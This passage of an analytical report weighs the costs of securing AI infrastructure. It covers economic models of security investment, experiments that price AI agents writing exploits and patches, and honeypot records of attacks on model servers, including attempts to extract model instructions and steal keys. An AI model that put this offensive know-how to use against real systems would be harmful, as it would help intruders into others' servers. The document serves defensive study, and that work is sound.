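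The firm also has to notice the attack. If it would detect the first year's breach only half the time, and would otherwise keep losing money, the expected cost of waiting rises to $300,000 and waiting loses its advantage. This is a serious problem for a new pilot, which has no record of normal use to compare against. Repairs may also become more expensive, as with Langflow's login. If buying the control late costs $600,000, the expected cost of waiting is $320,000.

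Böhme and Moore gave a different reason to wait in a model they called the "iterated weakest link". A defender faces several possible attacks and doesn't know exactly what each would cost the attacker, who does know. In each round the defender decides which weaknesses to fix, the attacker uses the cheapest attack still available, and the defender learns from the result. Attacks can stop before the defender has fixed everything, because the cheapest remaining attack can cost more than it earns.

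In an invented example, a break-in at Marlow earns an attacker $200. Attacking the gateway costs $50, the workflow builder $120, and each of the other three components more than $200. Protecting a component costs Marlow $500. If Marlow knew all this, it would protect only the gateway and the workflow builder, for $1,000. Since it doesn't, it can either protect all five components for $2,500 or wait and repair each one that is broken into. If each break-in costs Marlow $300 in model use, waiting leads to two break-ins and two $500 repairs, for a total of $1,600. Waiting costs less than protecting all five because Marlow doesn't pay to protect the three components that nobody would attack.

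Böhme and Moore concluded that underinvestment can be rational even when good defences are available, depending on how much the defender knows and the extra cost of upgrading after an attack. In their example, British banks secured cash machines and shop payments with chips. Criminals then used cloned cards at foreign machines that lacked the protection, and fraud on payments made without a physical card rose far above forecasts. Many banks later introduced card readers for online transactions.

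The weakness of this strategy is that learning from break-ins can be expensive. If each break-in costs Marlow $50,000, as in the first invented example, waiting costs $101,000, while protecting everything costs $2,500. The rounds may also not be independent, since a break-in at the gateway may give the attacker access to the other components.

A defender can sometimes buy the information instead. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extended the model to security work done before deployment, which reduces the defender's uncertainty and raises the attacker's cost. In the version with $300 break-ins, a test that correctly identified the two weak components would be worth up to $600 to Marlow, the difference between $1,600 and $1,000. With $50,000 break-ins, it would be worth up to $1,500, because Marlow would otherwise protect all five. Uncertainty is therefore a reason both to delay expensive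 controls and to spend something on testing at the start.

### Deploying a more capable system

So far the system itself has stayed fixed while the firm decides how to protect it. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, let the firm choose how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on security at the same time. The firm's profit is:

π = (θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)] × λαθ − d

Here α is how widely the firm deploys the system, d is its security spending, θ is the system's capability, and μ is how ready the organisation is to use it. The term α²/2 represents the increasing difficulty of fitting AI into more of the business. The probability of a breach is α/(α + d), which rises with wider deployment and falls with security spending. The damage from a breach is λαθ, where λ is how badly it would hurt this particular firm, given how well the firm's internal barriers contain an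 intruder.

For a given α, the first unit of security spending avoids λθ units of expected loss. If λθ is 1 or less, that unit doesn't pay for itself and the best d is zero. Otherwise the firm should spend until the last unit avoids exactly one unit of loss, which gives:

d = α(√(λθ) − 1)

The formula gives a breach probability of 1 when spending is zero. Choi interprets this to mean that the additional exposure from AI is entirely undefended while the firm's ordinary security is unchanged, not that intruders are certain to get in.

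A firm that underestimates λ can therefore rationally decide to spend nothing on security. Suppose θ is 1 and the firm believes λ is 1, when it is actually 4. The firm spends nothing and bears an expected loss of 4 per unit deployed. With the correct figure, it would have spent 1 per unit, which would have halved the breach probability and cut the expected loss to 2, for a total burden of 3. This agrees with Choi's general formula for the burden, 2√(λθ) − 1.

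The mistake also leads the firm to deploy too much. If μ is 5, the misinformed firm deploys 5 units and expects a profit of 12.5, but its true expected profit is −2.5. A firm that knew λ was 4 would deploy 3 units and make 4.5. Most of the difference comes from the missing security spending, since deploying 5 units with the right protection would have made 2.5. This error seems quite likely during initial deployment, when the firm may not have worked out what the system can reach.

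Choi's main result is a "deployment paradox", in which the firm uses less of the system when the system is better. When λθ is above 1, the best deployment is θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ). The next table uses λ = 4 and μ = 5.

| Capability θ | Deployment if there were no cyber risk | Best deployment | Security spending | Profit | Best deployment if authority stayed at its first level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
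| 1 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 9 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| 9 | 14 | 3 | 15 | 4.5 | 11 |

As θ rises from 1 to 4, the system becomes more useful, but the cost of protecting it and the remaining losses rise faster, so the firm cuts deployment from 3 units to 2 and doubles its security spending. Beyond θ = λ, which is 4 here, productivity gains outpace the security burden and deployment grows again, returning to 3 units at θ = 9. A firm that could keep its system at θ = 1 would refuse an upgrade to θ = 4 and gain from switching only if the new system's θ exceeded 9.

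These results depend on Choi's assumption that firms give more capable systems more authority. In the model, a more capable system has wider access to data and more freedom to act, so it does more damage when an intruder takes it over. Choi calls this "a scope condition", meaning that the model applies only to firms where it holds, and notes that no existing dataset records how much authority firms give to systems of different capability. In the last column of the table, a stronger system gets no more access than a weaker one, so the paradox disappears and deployment rises from 3 to 6 to 11. Marlow could break the link between capability and authority by giving its connector read-only access to the order system, whichever AI model it uses.

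Choi treats λ as something the firm inherits, because old networks and permissions are slow to change. This assumption suits a hospital with decades of connected systems better than a new pilot, whose owner can still decide what the system may access. At θ = 4, reducing λ from 4 to 1 raises the best level of deployment from 2 to 6 and the profit from 2 to 18. Limiting access early could therefore be worth more than a bigger monitoring budget, but the model doesn't include the cost of limiting access, and its units are too abstract to estimate it. Choi uses IBM's breach-cost figures to rank industries, with λ at 0.71 for retail and 2.00 for healthcare, but describes the results as illustrations, not estimates.

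### When the attacker responds

The models so far do not let the attacker adjust a budget, although the attacker in the iterated weakest link does choose a target. Gordon and Loeb treated the chance of an attack as fixed. In *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, Ebel and Mitra (2022) replaced that fixed chance with an attacker who makes strategic choices. The defender's best spending was then generally substantially higher than Gordon and Loeb's figure, and it could jump abruptly as the system's initial vulnerability changed.

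Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, separated two things a defender can buy. One is finding flaws before an attacker does, through automated tests and human testers. The other is fast repair after a break-in. A Stackelberg game is one in which one side commits first and the other sees the commitment before responding. Here the defender commits to a finding rate and a repair rate, and the attacker then chooses how much effort to put into searching. The chance of a break-in is:

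attacker's finding rate / (attacker's finding rate + defender's finding rate)

Once inside, the attacker earns money until the defender repairs the system. More testing makes the attacker less likely to win the race, and faster repair makes winning less valuable. The attacker gives up when even the first bit of effort would not pay, which happens when:

defender's finding rate × repair rate ≥ (attacker's gain × attacker's productivity) / attacker's cost

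The gain is what the attacker earns per unit of time inside the system, productivity is how quickly a unit of effort finds a flaw, and cost is the price of that unit of effort. Halving the attacker's cost doubles the threshold the defender must reach. The defender can reach it through testing, repair or both, but may decide that full deterrence costs more than the losses it would prevent.

Majumdar and Chavan then varied the attacker's cost and kept everything else constant. The defender's finding rate and repair rate both start at 1. Raising the finding rate by one unit costs 0.6, and raising the repair rate by the same amount costs 1.2. The defender loses 8 for each unit of time that an intruder is inside.

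| Attacker's cost per unit of effort | Best finding rate | Best repair rate | Extra spending on finding flaws | Extra spending on repair | Chance of a break-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 1.00 | 2.40 | 0 | 1.68 | 73% |
| 0.25 | 1.21 | 2.30 | 0.13 | 1.56 | 58% |
| 0.6 | 3.65 | 1.83 | 1.59 | 0.99 | 0% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

When attacks cost 0.6, the defender spends more on finding flaws than on repair and deters the attacker completely. As attacks become cheaper, the attacker searches harder and deterrence becomes too expensive, so the defender shifts spending to repair. At 0.125, the defender buys no additional testing. It accepts that most of these races end in a break-in and tries to keep each break-in short. Its spending and losses total 4.10, compared with 6.57 for a defender who can buy only testing, and its expected time under compromise is 0.30 instead of 0.79.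 When attacks cost 4 or more, the defender's starting rates are enough to deter them, and spending on both testing and repair falls to zero.

These figures are calculated optima. Majumdar and Chavan also simulated the race with random waiting times, in five settings where the attacker's cost was 1. With no extra spending, the simulated chance of a break-in was 49.8%, against a predicted 50%. With extra testing alone, it was 33.3%, and the average time under compromise was 0.334. With extra repair alone, break-ins were slightly more common, at 35.9%, but the average time under compromise was shorter, at 0.219. The close match between simulation and prediction confirms the algebra but is not evidence about real attackers, because the simulation uses the same assumptions as the formulas, and Majumdar and Chavan chose the parameters for illustration.

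If attacks on new AI infrastructure are very cheap, the model favours spending on response over an exhaustive search for flaws. But the model assumes that the defender already has a working repair team, and a pilot that nobody owns may have a repair rate close to zero. Deterrence then requires a much higher finding rate. With the attacker's cost set at 1, a defender with a repair rate of 1 needs a finding rate of 4, while one with a repair rate of 0.1 needs a finding rate of 40. For a firm with such a pilot, the cheapest improvement may be to name somebody who can switch the server off.

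Fast repair also helps less when the damage comes at once. Majumdar and Chavan assumed that losses grow with the time an intruder spends inside, which fits stolen computing power well but copied documents poorly. The race also does not describe misconfigurations such as a missing password. For flaws that do take effort to find, the right split between testing and repair depends heavily on the attacker's cost, which the model does not give in dollars.

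## Experiments that price an attack and a repair

Since 2024, several groups have measured part of the attacker's cost in dollars. They give an AI agent (a language model that can run programs and react to the results) a known vulnerability and ask it to write an exploit, the code that turns the vulnerability into access. They divide the cost of running the model by the number of exploits that worked. Other groups have priced patches in much the same way. An exploit cost between 23 cents and about $2,000, and a patch between 58 cents and more than $8,000. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the experimenters gave the agent and what they counted as a cost.

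### The price of an exploit

An early figure comes from *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024). Its GPT-4 agent cost $3.52 per run and succeeded 40% of the time, so each successful exploit cost $8.80, including failed runs. The comparison figure of $25 for a human expert was based on an assumed, not measured, half hour of work at $50 an hour.

A year later, the cost had apparently fallen to about $1 per flaw. In *Can AI weaponize new CVEs in under 15 minutes?*, valmarelox described a system that reads the public notice and the patch for a flaw, then writes an exploit and a small test application that contains the flaw. It runs the exploit against the flawed version and the patched one, and discards any exploit that works on both. The process took 10 to 15 minutes per flaw, and valmarelox announced ten working exploits.

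The post does not give the number of flaws the system attempted. At $1 per attempt, ten successes would cost $1 each if the system made ten attempts, but $10 each if it made a hundred. The targets were also unusually easy to attack, because the system had built them. In one failed attempt, the exploit targeted a bug that the system had added to its own test application. A real company may use the same package without ever running the flawed code. The post also included an invitation to join a waiting list, so it was partly an advertisement.

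Benchmarks with a fixed list of tasks make it possible to count the cost of failed attempts as well as successful ones. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026) averages the cost over all 869 tasks in ExploitGym. Its agents, running on the open-weight model GLM-5.2 (one whose files anyone can download), succeeded on 79 tasks at $4.80 per task attempted, or $53 per exploit. With the newer GLM-5.3, they succeeded on 157 tasks at $116 per exploit. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 129 at $239 per exploit.

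Moving from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 yielded 78 more exploits and raised the total cost by about $14,000, or roughly $180 per additional exploit. These additional exploits cost more than the first set, so an attacker who can settle for easy flaws pays much less than one who needs a way into a particular product. Even the best of the three systems failed on more than 80% of the tasks.

The highest price comes from the test of the strongest model. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, tested the company's Claude Mythos Preview, which was restricted to selected partners. They gave the model 21 patches for the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, without source code. It found a way to crash the machine using 18 of the patched flaws, for a total of about $2,200. For eight, it also wrote an exploit that gave an ordinary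 user full control, for a total of $15,700, or nearly $2,000 each. The model made three attempts at each flaw, but the post does not itemise the cost of the failures or include the cost of the staff who built the test environment.

These Windows exploits only help an intruder who can already run programs on the machine, and the $2,000 doesn't include the cost of gaining that access.

Speed may matter more than price. Xiao and colleagues also gave the model 18 patches for the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, and it wrote eight working exploits in about 12 hours, the first in under an hour. These times count only the fastest successful attempt at each step, and the post gives no price for the work. Human experts have usually been much slower. The post cites a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit.

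Heelan (2026) had been more cautious in January, in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*. His agents had written exploits for QuickJS, a JavaScript interpreter at least ten times less complex than those in Chrome and Firefox. He thought models would probably manage the harder targets too, but said nobody could be sure until someone paid to try. The Firefox result answers much of that question, but not all of it, because the model attacked the JavaScript engine without the browser and other protections that normally surround it.

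Nobody was defending the target in any of these experiments. This is fairly realistic for writing an exploit, since a real attacker can also practise on a private copy. Defenders can respond when the attacker uses the exploit on somebody.

### Agents and paid testers on one network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) examines what an attack costs on a live network. Ten professionals and several agents tested a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. Each professional received $2,000 and worked for up to ten hours. The researchers ran two versions of their own agent, ARTEMIS, for 16 hours each and scored the first ten hours.

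The more expensive version cost $944, or $105 per valid finding. It came second overall, and nine of the 11 vulnerabilities it reported were real. The cheaper version cost $291, or $49 per valid finding. It beat half of the professionals, but only six of its 11 reports were valid. Both costs per finding are a little high because the bills include six hours that the researchers did not score.

The ten professionals made 69 valid findings, counting repeats, at a cost of $290 per finding under the flat fee. Lin and colleagues also quote a wage of $60 an hour for such work. At that rate, with ten hours per tester, each finding would cost $87, making the professionals cheaper than the better agent. Whether AI is cheaper than human attackers here depends on the version of the agent and the pay one assumes for testers.

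The agents' costs also exclude supervision. A researcher watched every run, ready to stop it, and someone from the IT department monitored the network. The IT staff knew about the test and approved actions that they would normally have blocked, so the price is for attacking a network with weaker defences than usual. Two of the other agents refused the task, and a third stalled before finding anything.

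Once an attacker is inside a network, taking over accounts can cost little. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025) started its agent inside a test network and reported an average of $17.47 in model fees for each account the agent took over.

### The price of a patch

The fairest comparison of attack and repair tests the same agents on the same flaws, as *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) does. *BountyBench* collected 40 vulnerabilities for which companies had paid bounties of $10 to $30,485. Some were in AI software such as the developer platform Lunary. Eight agents, with up to three attempts each, tried to exploit every flaw from a description and, separately, to patch it.

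For six of the eight agents, a successful patch cost more than a successful exploit. The gap was widest for a custom agent running GPT-4.1, at $1.45 per patch and 23 cents per exploit. With Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a patch cost $2.34 and an exploit $1.74. Patches cost less than exploits with OpenAI's Codex, at 58 cents and $1.15 in its cheaper version. Zhang, Ji and colleagues suggest that agents designed for coding have better tools for patching.

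These figures assume that the costs in *BountyBench* are totals for all 40 flaws. The paper labels them "per task", but some are higher than its limits on run length would allow for a single flaw. The ratios between patch and exploit costs are the same on either reading.

Finding an unknown flaw was far harder than using or fixing a known one. The best agent found five of the 40 flaws on its own, at about $25 each.

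The US defence research agency, DARPA, ran a much larger test, the AI Cyber Challenge, in which seven teams built systems that had to find and patch flaws without human help. According to its *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems found 54 and patched 43 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in real open-source software. Patches took 45 minutes on average, and the average cost was about $152 "per competition task".

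That last figure is the average cost per success, which DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines as a proof that a flaw exists, a patch, a verdict on a bug report, or a bundle linking such items. A single repaired flaw could therefore count several times, and several teams could score on it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws* nevertheless gave the figure as the average cost "to find and patch a vulnerability". The teams spent $359,000 on computing and models, or about $8,350 for each of the 43 planted flaws they patched. This overstates the price of a repair, because the teams were duplicating each other's work and also looking for other flaws. One team working alone would presumably have paid an amount between the two figures.

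A machine-written patch can also be wrong. For *SoK*, an analysis of the competition, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) gave two simple agents the 63 planted flaws, along with a proof of each. Claude Code produced 33 valid patches for $119.53 ($3.62 each), and the other agent produced 31 for $221.69 ($7.15 each). People had to read the patches to learn which were valid, because some passed every automatic check but were still wrong. Of the flaws with a patch that passed, 38% had no correct patch from Claude Code, and 46% had none from the other agent.

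That reading took two person-weeks. At $60 an hour, it would cost $4,800, about 14 times the combined bill for both models, and would raise the average cost of a valid patch to roughly $80.

Newer agents can still write patches that stop a crash without fixing its cause. In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) first ran Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol on 300 older patching tasks, with a limit of $5 per task. It stopped the original crash in 97.3% of them, so a patch that passed this test cost at most $5.14 on average, including the cost of failed attempts. In one example, an agent's patch added a check where the program crashed but left the underlying mistake in another part of the code, so similar inputs could still trigger it.

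Shen and colleagues then built 213 tasks in which the crash did not point to the faulty code. The top three agents still stopped more than 97% of the original crashes, but they solved only about half of the tasks when the researchers tried related inputs and checked that the program still behaved properly. Performance levelled off at spending well below the limit, and 67 of the tasks were not solved by any agent.

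### Both sides in one table

| Task | Success rate | Dollars per success | What the price covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | | | |
| Exploit for a published flaw, GPT-4 (2024) | 40% | $8.80 | Model fees, including failures |
| Exploit against a self-built test application (2025) | 10 exploits, attempts unknown | About $1 | Unclear |
| Exploit for one of 40 bounty flaws, eight agents (2025) | 32.5–67.5% | $0.23–$13.07 | Model fees, including failures |
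| ExploitGym task, three systems (2026) | 9–18% | $53–$239 | Model costs, including failures |
| Windows exploit from a patch, Mythos Preview (2026) | 38% | About $2,000 | Model fees, failures not itemised |
| Valid finding on a live network, two agents (2025) | 55% and 82% of reports | $49 and $105 | Model fees, without supervision |
| **Repair** | | | |
| Patch for one of the same 40 bounty flaws (2025) | 35–90% | $0.58–$21.29 | Model fees, including failures |
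| Patch for a planted flaw, two simple agents (2026) | 52% and 49% | $3.62 and $7.15 | Model fees; about $80 with human checking |
| Any scored success in the DARPA final (2025) | Not comparable | $152 | Computing and model fees |
| Planted flaw patched in the DARPA final (2025) | 68% | About $8,350 | All seven teams' computing and model fees |
| Patch that stops the original crash, GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | 97% | At most $5.14 | Model fees, without checking for correctness |

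The $2,000 Windows exploit and the $5 patch make the worst comparison in the table, though the most obvious one, because they involve different flaws and the patch may not be correct. Only the *BountyBench* rows use the same flaws and agents for attack and repair, and in most cases each costs a few dollars. Taken alone, the table suggests that neither side has much of an advantage.

### From a written patch to an installed one

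Marlow doesn't write patches, but it has to hear about each one, test it, choose a time when the assistant can be offline, and install it. None of the experiments include a dollar estimate for this work.

If the contractor takes three hours to install each patch at $60 an hour, a patch costs $180 and 20 patches a year cost $3,600. AI can raise this bill even when only defenders use it. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that examined more than 300,000 public vulnerability records, found that the number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026. If the number doubled for Marlow's five components, the contractor would have to install 40 patches, at a cost of $7,200.

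Delaying a patch also costs money. If an unpatched Marlow server had a 0.1% chance each day of a break-in that costs $50,000, waiting a week would add about $350 in expected losses, and waiting 60 days would add about $2,900. With these invented numbers, waiting costs more than both the patch and the contractor.

Real delays are often longer than a week. Windows Autopatch, which Xiao and colleagues consider relatively fast, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a company's devices and forces a restart on day 11. Lbath and colleagues cite earlier research in which patches for some company software took more than six months to reach 90% of machines. A US health research official told Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* that health care takes 491 days on average to patch a vulnerability, while other sectors take 60 to 90. These figures measure different things, and the official's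 came without a method, but any of these delays leaves time for an exploit that takes a few hours to write.

The attacker also has expenses that the table leaves out. He needs targets that he can reach and that have not yet installed the patch. If each one earns him $50, as in the earlier invented campaign, a $2,000 exploit needs 40 victims to break even, and a $116 exploit needs three. Each installed patch leaves him fewer targets, so a slow roll-out makes it easier for him to recover what he spent.

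### Whom cheap AI favours

Attackers and defenders can buy the same models, and the *BountyBench* results are roughly consistent with AI lowering the cost of writing code equally for both, although patches were more often the more expensive to write. But an attacker can test an exploit by running it, and loses a few dollars if it fails. A patch can pass its tests and still be wrong, so a defender has to pay for further checking or take the risk.

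AI can reduce the cost of writing an exploit and a patch equally and still make the attack's total cost fall by a larger percentage than the repair's. Suppose an exploit costs $5,000 to write and $1,000 to use, while a patch costs $5,000 to write and $180 to install at each of 100 companies. If AI cuts both writing costs by 90%, the total cost of the attack falls by 75%, from $6,000 to $1,500, while the total cost of the repair falls by about 20%, from $23,000 to $18,500.

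| Invented figures | Before AI | After AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | $6,000 | $1,500 | 75% |
| Developers and 100 companies together | $23,000 | $18,500 | about 20% |
| One company | $180 | $180 | none |

The attacker gains most because writing made up most of his costs. This result would change if AI also made testing and installation cheaper, and *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) expects that AI may help defenders most at those stages. *SoK* rated AI systems on each stage of this work and found that repair was the least measured stage, so little can be said yet about how large the saving might be.

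*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that attackers have an advantage in small or neglected software because, as Carlini and colleagues expected, cheap exploits make it worth attacking. Many AI components are young and have few users, so this argument fits them quite well. Their owners can use the same AI agents to look for flaws, but somebody has to decide to do so.

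Extra money may also help attackers more than defenders. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), two of the three models named in the cost comparison solved more hacking puzzles when their budgets rose. On a defensive test, which asked agents questions about an attack, using tools more did not reliably improve their answers. One model made more than 100 tool calls and still levelled off at a lower score. This evidence is thin because the two tests differ in much more than whether they measure attack or defence.

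Lbath and colleagues found no noticeable change in the time from a vulnerability's disclosure to its exploitation, or from a report to a fix. If attackers had already gained a large advantage, public records should show the first interval shrinking. Criminals may not yet have had the best models, or writing exploits may never have been what held most of them back. *Demystifying the Mythos* cites Verizon's finding that attackers exploited vulnerabilities in 20% of breaches and abused credentials in 22%, and an attacker with a stolen password doesn't need an exploit. Decoy servers give more direct evidence of how soon attackers reach AI software.

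Restricting access to the best models is unlikely to protect defenders for long. Lbath and colleagues found that open-weight models caught up within months at finding flaws and proving them real, and an open-weight model produced the cheapest exploits on ExploitGym.

The more hopeful view is that a program contains a finite number of flaws. If searching for them is cheap, developers could check their code before releasing it, and both sides could reach the far end of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve, where the attacker has little left to find.

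The evidence for such a decline is mixed. Lbath and colleagues cite one study that found no clear depletion in mature software and another that found fewer flaws in the OpenBSD operating system after years of audits. In 2026, reports of severe flaws at least a decade old were several times as frequent as before. This could mean that AI is reducing an old stock of flaws, or equally that the stock was larger than anyone thought. According to an older estimate, a secretly held flaw has about a 5.7% chance per year of being rediscovered by someone else. At that rate, a year of searching by defenders would remove only about six of every 100 flaws an attacker was keeping secret. That share should rise if both sides use similar models.

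Finding flaws is also easier than eliminating them. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that more than 99% of the vulnerabilities Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched. Lbath and colleagues cite a study of 4,080 security fixes in which about 7% failed to remove the flaw completely.

AI infrastructure is unlikely to run out of flaws soon because its developers keep adding code. If AI doubles both the rate at which they fix flaws and the rate at which they introduce them, the stock of flaws stays the same. A company that never installs the new version keeps the old flaws, and fixing the code doesn't protect a database that its owner left without a password. For a first deployment, the finite-stock argument is mostly a reason to expect better software in a few years, if the company installs the updates.

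## Decoy servers and the time to first attack

An exploit can harm Marlow only once someone tries it on one of its servers. Decoy servers, or honeypots, give some idea of how soon that happens. A decoy has no legitimate users, so anyone who connects was either looking for such a machine or trying addresses at random.

### How a decoy works

The simplest decoys only imitate a program. Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *OllamaDrama*, built two imitations of Ollama with no model behind them and copied the reply delays they measured on a real Ollama server, including a wait of almost a minute when a visitor asks for a model that is not yet loaded. One imitation gives every visitor the same answers. The other keeps track of each visitor's requests and can repeat a phrase or solve a simple sum, because many visitors test a model that way.

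Other decoys run the real program, so researchers can watch what intruders do after breaking in. But an intruder may use the machine to attack somebody else. Karl, Musch and colleagues (2022), in *No Keys to the Kingdom Required*, ran 18 real programs but blocked outgoing remote logins and monitored each machine's processor and network use. When an intruder used too much of either, they shut the machine down and restored a clean copy. Zenity Labs' *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, from the research team of an AI security company, describes the same trade-off, in which a decoy with too few restrictions can harm other people, but one with too many looks fake and its owner learns very little.

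A decoy's log can show the time of the first contact, the first attack and the first serious attempt. A contact is any connection, including a harmless request for information. An attack is an attempt to make the server do something its owner would not allow, such as run a command. In a serious attempt, the intruder goes after something valuable, such as stored keys or computing power.

These events can be hours apart. In Orca Security's *2023 Honeypotting in the Cloud Report* (2023), strangers reached a web decoy within three minutes and opened decoy storage folders within an hour, but took up to eight hours to use the keys inside the folders.

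The time to first attack also depends on when researchers start counting. They count from when the server goes online if the weakness is a missing password, and usually from when the flaw is published if it is a vulnerability. The time from publication to the first observed attack that uses the flaw is called the time to exploit.

### Programs without a password

Karl and colleagues provide the best measurements that start when a decoy goes online, although the 18 programs they used were not AI products. All 18 let a stranger run commands or database queries if the owner leaves them open. Some are closely related to AI infrastructure, such as Hadoop, which runs jobs on a cluster of machines, and Jupyter, in which data scientists write and run code. A firewall protected each decoy until it was ready. Karl and colleagues left the decoys online for four weeks in June and July 2021 and counted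 an attack only when somebody ran a system command.

| Program | Hours until the first successful attack | Successful attacks in four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Hadoop | 0.8 | 1,921 |
| WordPress | 2.8 | 9 |
| Docker | 6.7 | 132 |
| Jupyter Notebook | 48.0 | 99 |
| Jupyter Lab | 133.7 | 29 |
| Jenkins | 172.4 | 4 |
| Grav | 355.1 | 1 |
| The other eleven programs | More than 672 | 0 |

Attackers took over an open Hadoop server in 48 minutes, but eleven of the 18 programs survived all four weeks, so the median program lasted longer than the experiment. Luck also affects the individual times, because there was only one decoy for each program. After the early attack on WordPress, nobody attacked it again for over a week, and Karl and colleagues thought the fast start was probably a coincidence.

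WordPress and Grav are open to attack for a different reason from the others. After copying the files to a server, the owner chooses an administrator's password on a web page that anyone can reach. The first visitor to fill in the page becomes the administrator. Attackers can no longer get in this way once the owner has set the password, so these two applications are most at risk at the start.

The danger depends on how long the owner takes to finish the installation. Successful attacks on the WordPress decoy came about 71 hours apart on average. If they arrived at random at that rate, an owner who finished in ten minutes would have about a 1 in 400 chance of an attacker getting in first. For an owner who copied the files on Friday evening and came back 60 hours later, the chance would be 57%. Joomla, a similar program, removed most of this risk in 2017. In the situation an outsider would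 face, its installer requires the person to prove ownership by deleting a randomly named file from the server.

Open servers also tend to stay open. Karl and colleagues scanned the internet and found 4,221 of them, then checked each every three hours for four weeks. About 10% closed within six hours, perhaps because their owners had just finished installing them, but more than half were still open at the end. Only 139 were still online and had been fixed, and attackers may have completed the installation on some of those.

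The scan also suggests why attackers arrive so soon. Karl and colleagues used 64 rented machines with 48 processor cores each and covered about 3.5 billion addresses, almost the whole IPv4 internet, in 22 hours. At an assumed price of 5 cents per core-hour, the scan would cost about $3,400, or 80 cents for each open server. An attacker interested in only one program would need far less computing.

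### Who visits a model server

GreyNoise recorded 91,403 "attack sessions" on its Ollama decoys between October 2025 and January 2026, a number that Security Boulevard's *Attackers Probing Popular LLMs Looking for Access to APIs* (2026) repeated. Two addresses produced 80,469 of them, or 88%, in eleven days from 28 December. Whoever used them tried the names of more than 73 models, apparently to find servers that would pass requests on to a paid commercial model, and sent harmless prompts such as "hi" or a question about how many states there are in the United States. Most of these sessions were contacts by the definitions above.

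GreyNoise nevertheless attributed them to a professional attacker who was compiling a list of targets, because the same two addresses had been used to exploit more than 200 vulnerabilities. The inference is reasonable, but nobody has shown what the attacker did with the list.

The other campaign used Ollama's model download function. A visitor asks the server to fetch a model from an address the visitor controls. If the server connects, the visitor knows the trick works and may be able to make the server contact other machines, including ones on its owner's private network. The requests came from 62 addresses in 27 countries, but 99% had the same technical fingerprint, which suggests they came from the same tool. GreyNoise thought the senders were probably security researchers or bug bounty hunters. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Using Ollama's Model Downloader as a Server-Side Weapon* describes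 the same kind of probing in spring 2026 and attributes it to attackers. Visitors' intentions are largely guesswork because logs record only what they sent.

Elzer and colleagues ran four decoys for 84 days, from June to September 2026, two in a commercial cloud and two at a university. They logged 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses. One address sent 63,690 of these, while the median address sent two or three requests. Most visitors were trying to find out what the server was and which models it had. Some tried to install cryptocurrency miners, read files outside the permitted folders or make the model reveal its instructions.

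Elzer and colleagues also counted how many addresses visited more than one decoy. Those counts imply that each decoy had between about 1,050 and 1,240 different visitors. If they had arrived evenly, a new address would have reached each decoy slightly more often than once every two hours. Marlow should therefore expect strangers to find an open Ollama server on its first day, though most will only ask a question and leave.

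Zenity Labs used decoys of Ollama, LiteLLM and two other products between February and June 2026 to divide such visits into steps. Visitors first check that the server is running, often by sending "hello". Zenity counted about 60,000 such requests from 235 addresses. Next they find out which models the server offers, usually by reading the list it gives to anyone who asks. About 1,000 addresses did this some 31,000 times in total. Finally, some visitors test what the model can do, for example by asking it to list the files on the machine. One address sent "hello" to 31 models behind a LiteLLM gateway while trying 40 different keys, including LiteLLM's well-known default.

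None of these steps requires a vulnerability, and Zenity acknowledged that benign researchers use the same methods. It suspected a malicious campaign because of the volume and because other security services had flagged nine of the ten busiest addresses. Zenity also wrote that attackers struck its decoys "almost immediately", with real attacks from the first day, but did not give a time in hours.

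### From a question to stolen keys

*Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, by the cloud security company Wiz, gives the most detail about serious attempts. Wiz ran decoys of LiteLLM, Langflow, Ollama and several other AI products in 2026. LiteLLM has a page where administrators can test a new connector by entering the command that starts it. Intruders entered a command that installed a cryptocurrency miner and then answered as a working connector would, so the test appeared to succeed. Others copied LiteLLM's master key from the running program's memory, because the key was not stored in a file. On a Langflow decoy, an intruder hid a miner in a folder with the same name as the settings folder of Anthropic's Claude Code.

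These intruders, or whoever wrote their tools, had studied the products closely. Wiz doesn't report how many intruders there were or the time to first attack, so its account can't be used to estimate Marlow's risk. Wiz advises treating any AI server that is on the internet without a password as already compromised. This is a sensible rule for someone who has just found such a server, but the eleven programs that nobody broke into in 2021 suggest that the server won't always have been compromised.

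Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) gives times for a Langflow vulnerability that let anyone run code on an exposed server with a single request and no password. Langflow's developers disclosed the vulnerability at 20:05 UTC on 17 March 2026, and Sysdig put vulnerable decoys online within hours.

The first attack came at 16:04 the next day, almost exactly 20 hours after publication. It ran a harmless command and sent the result to an outside address, which was enough to confirm that the flaw could be exploited. Within hours, another visitor looked through folders and tried to download a second program. A serious attempt came nearly 25 hours after publication, when an intruder copied the server's settings, where a real company would usually keep its keys.

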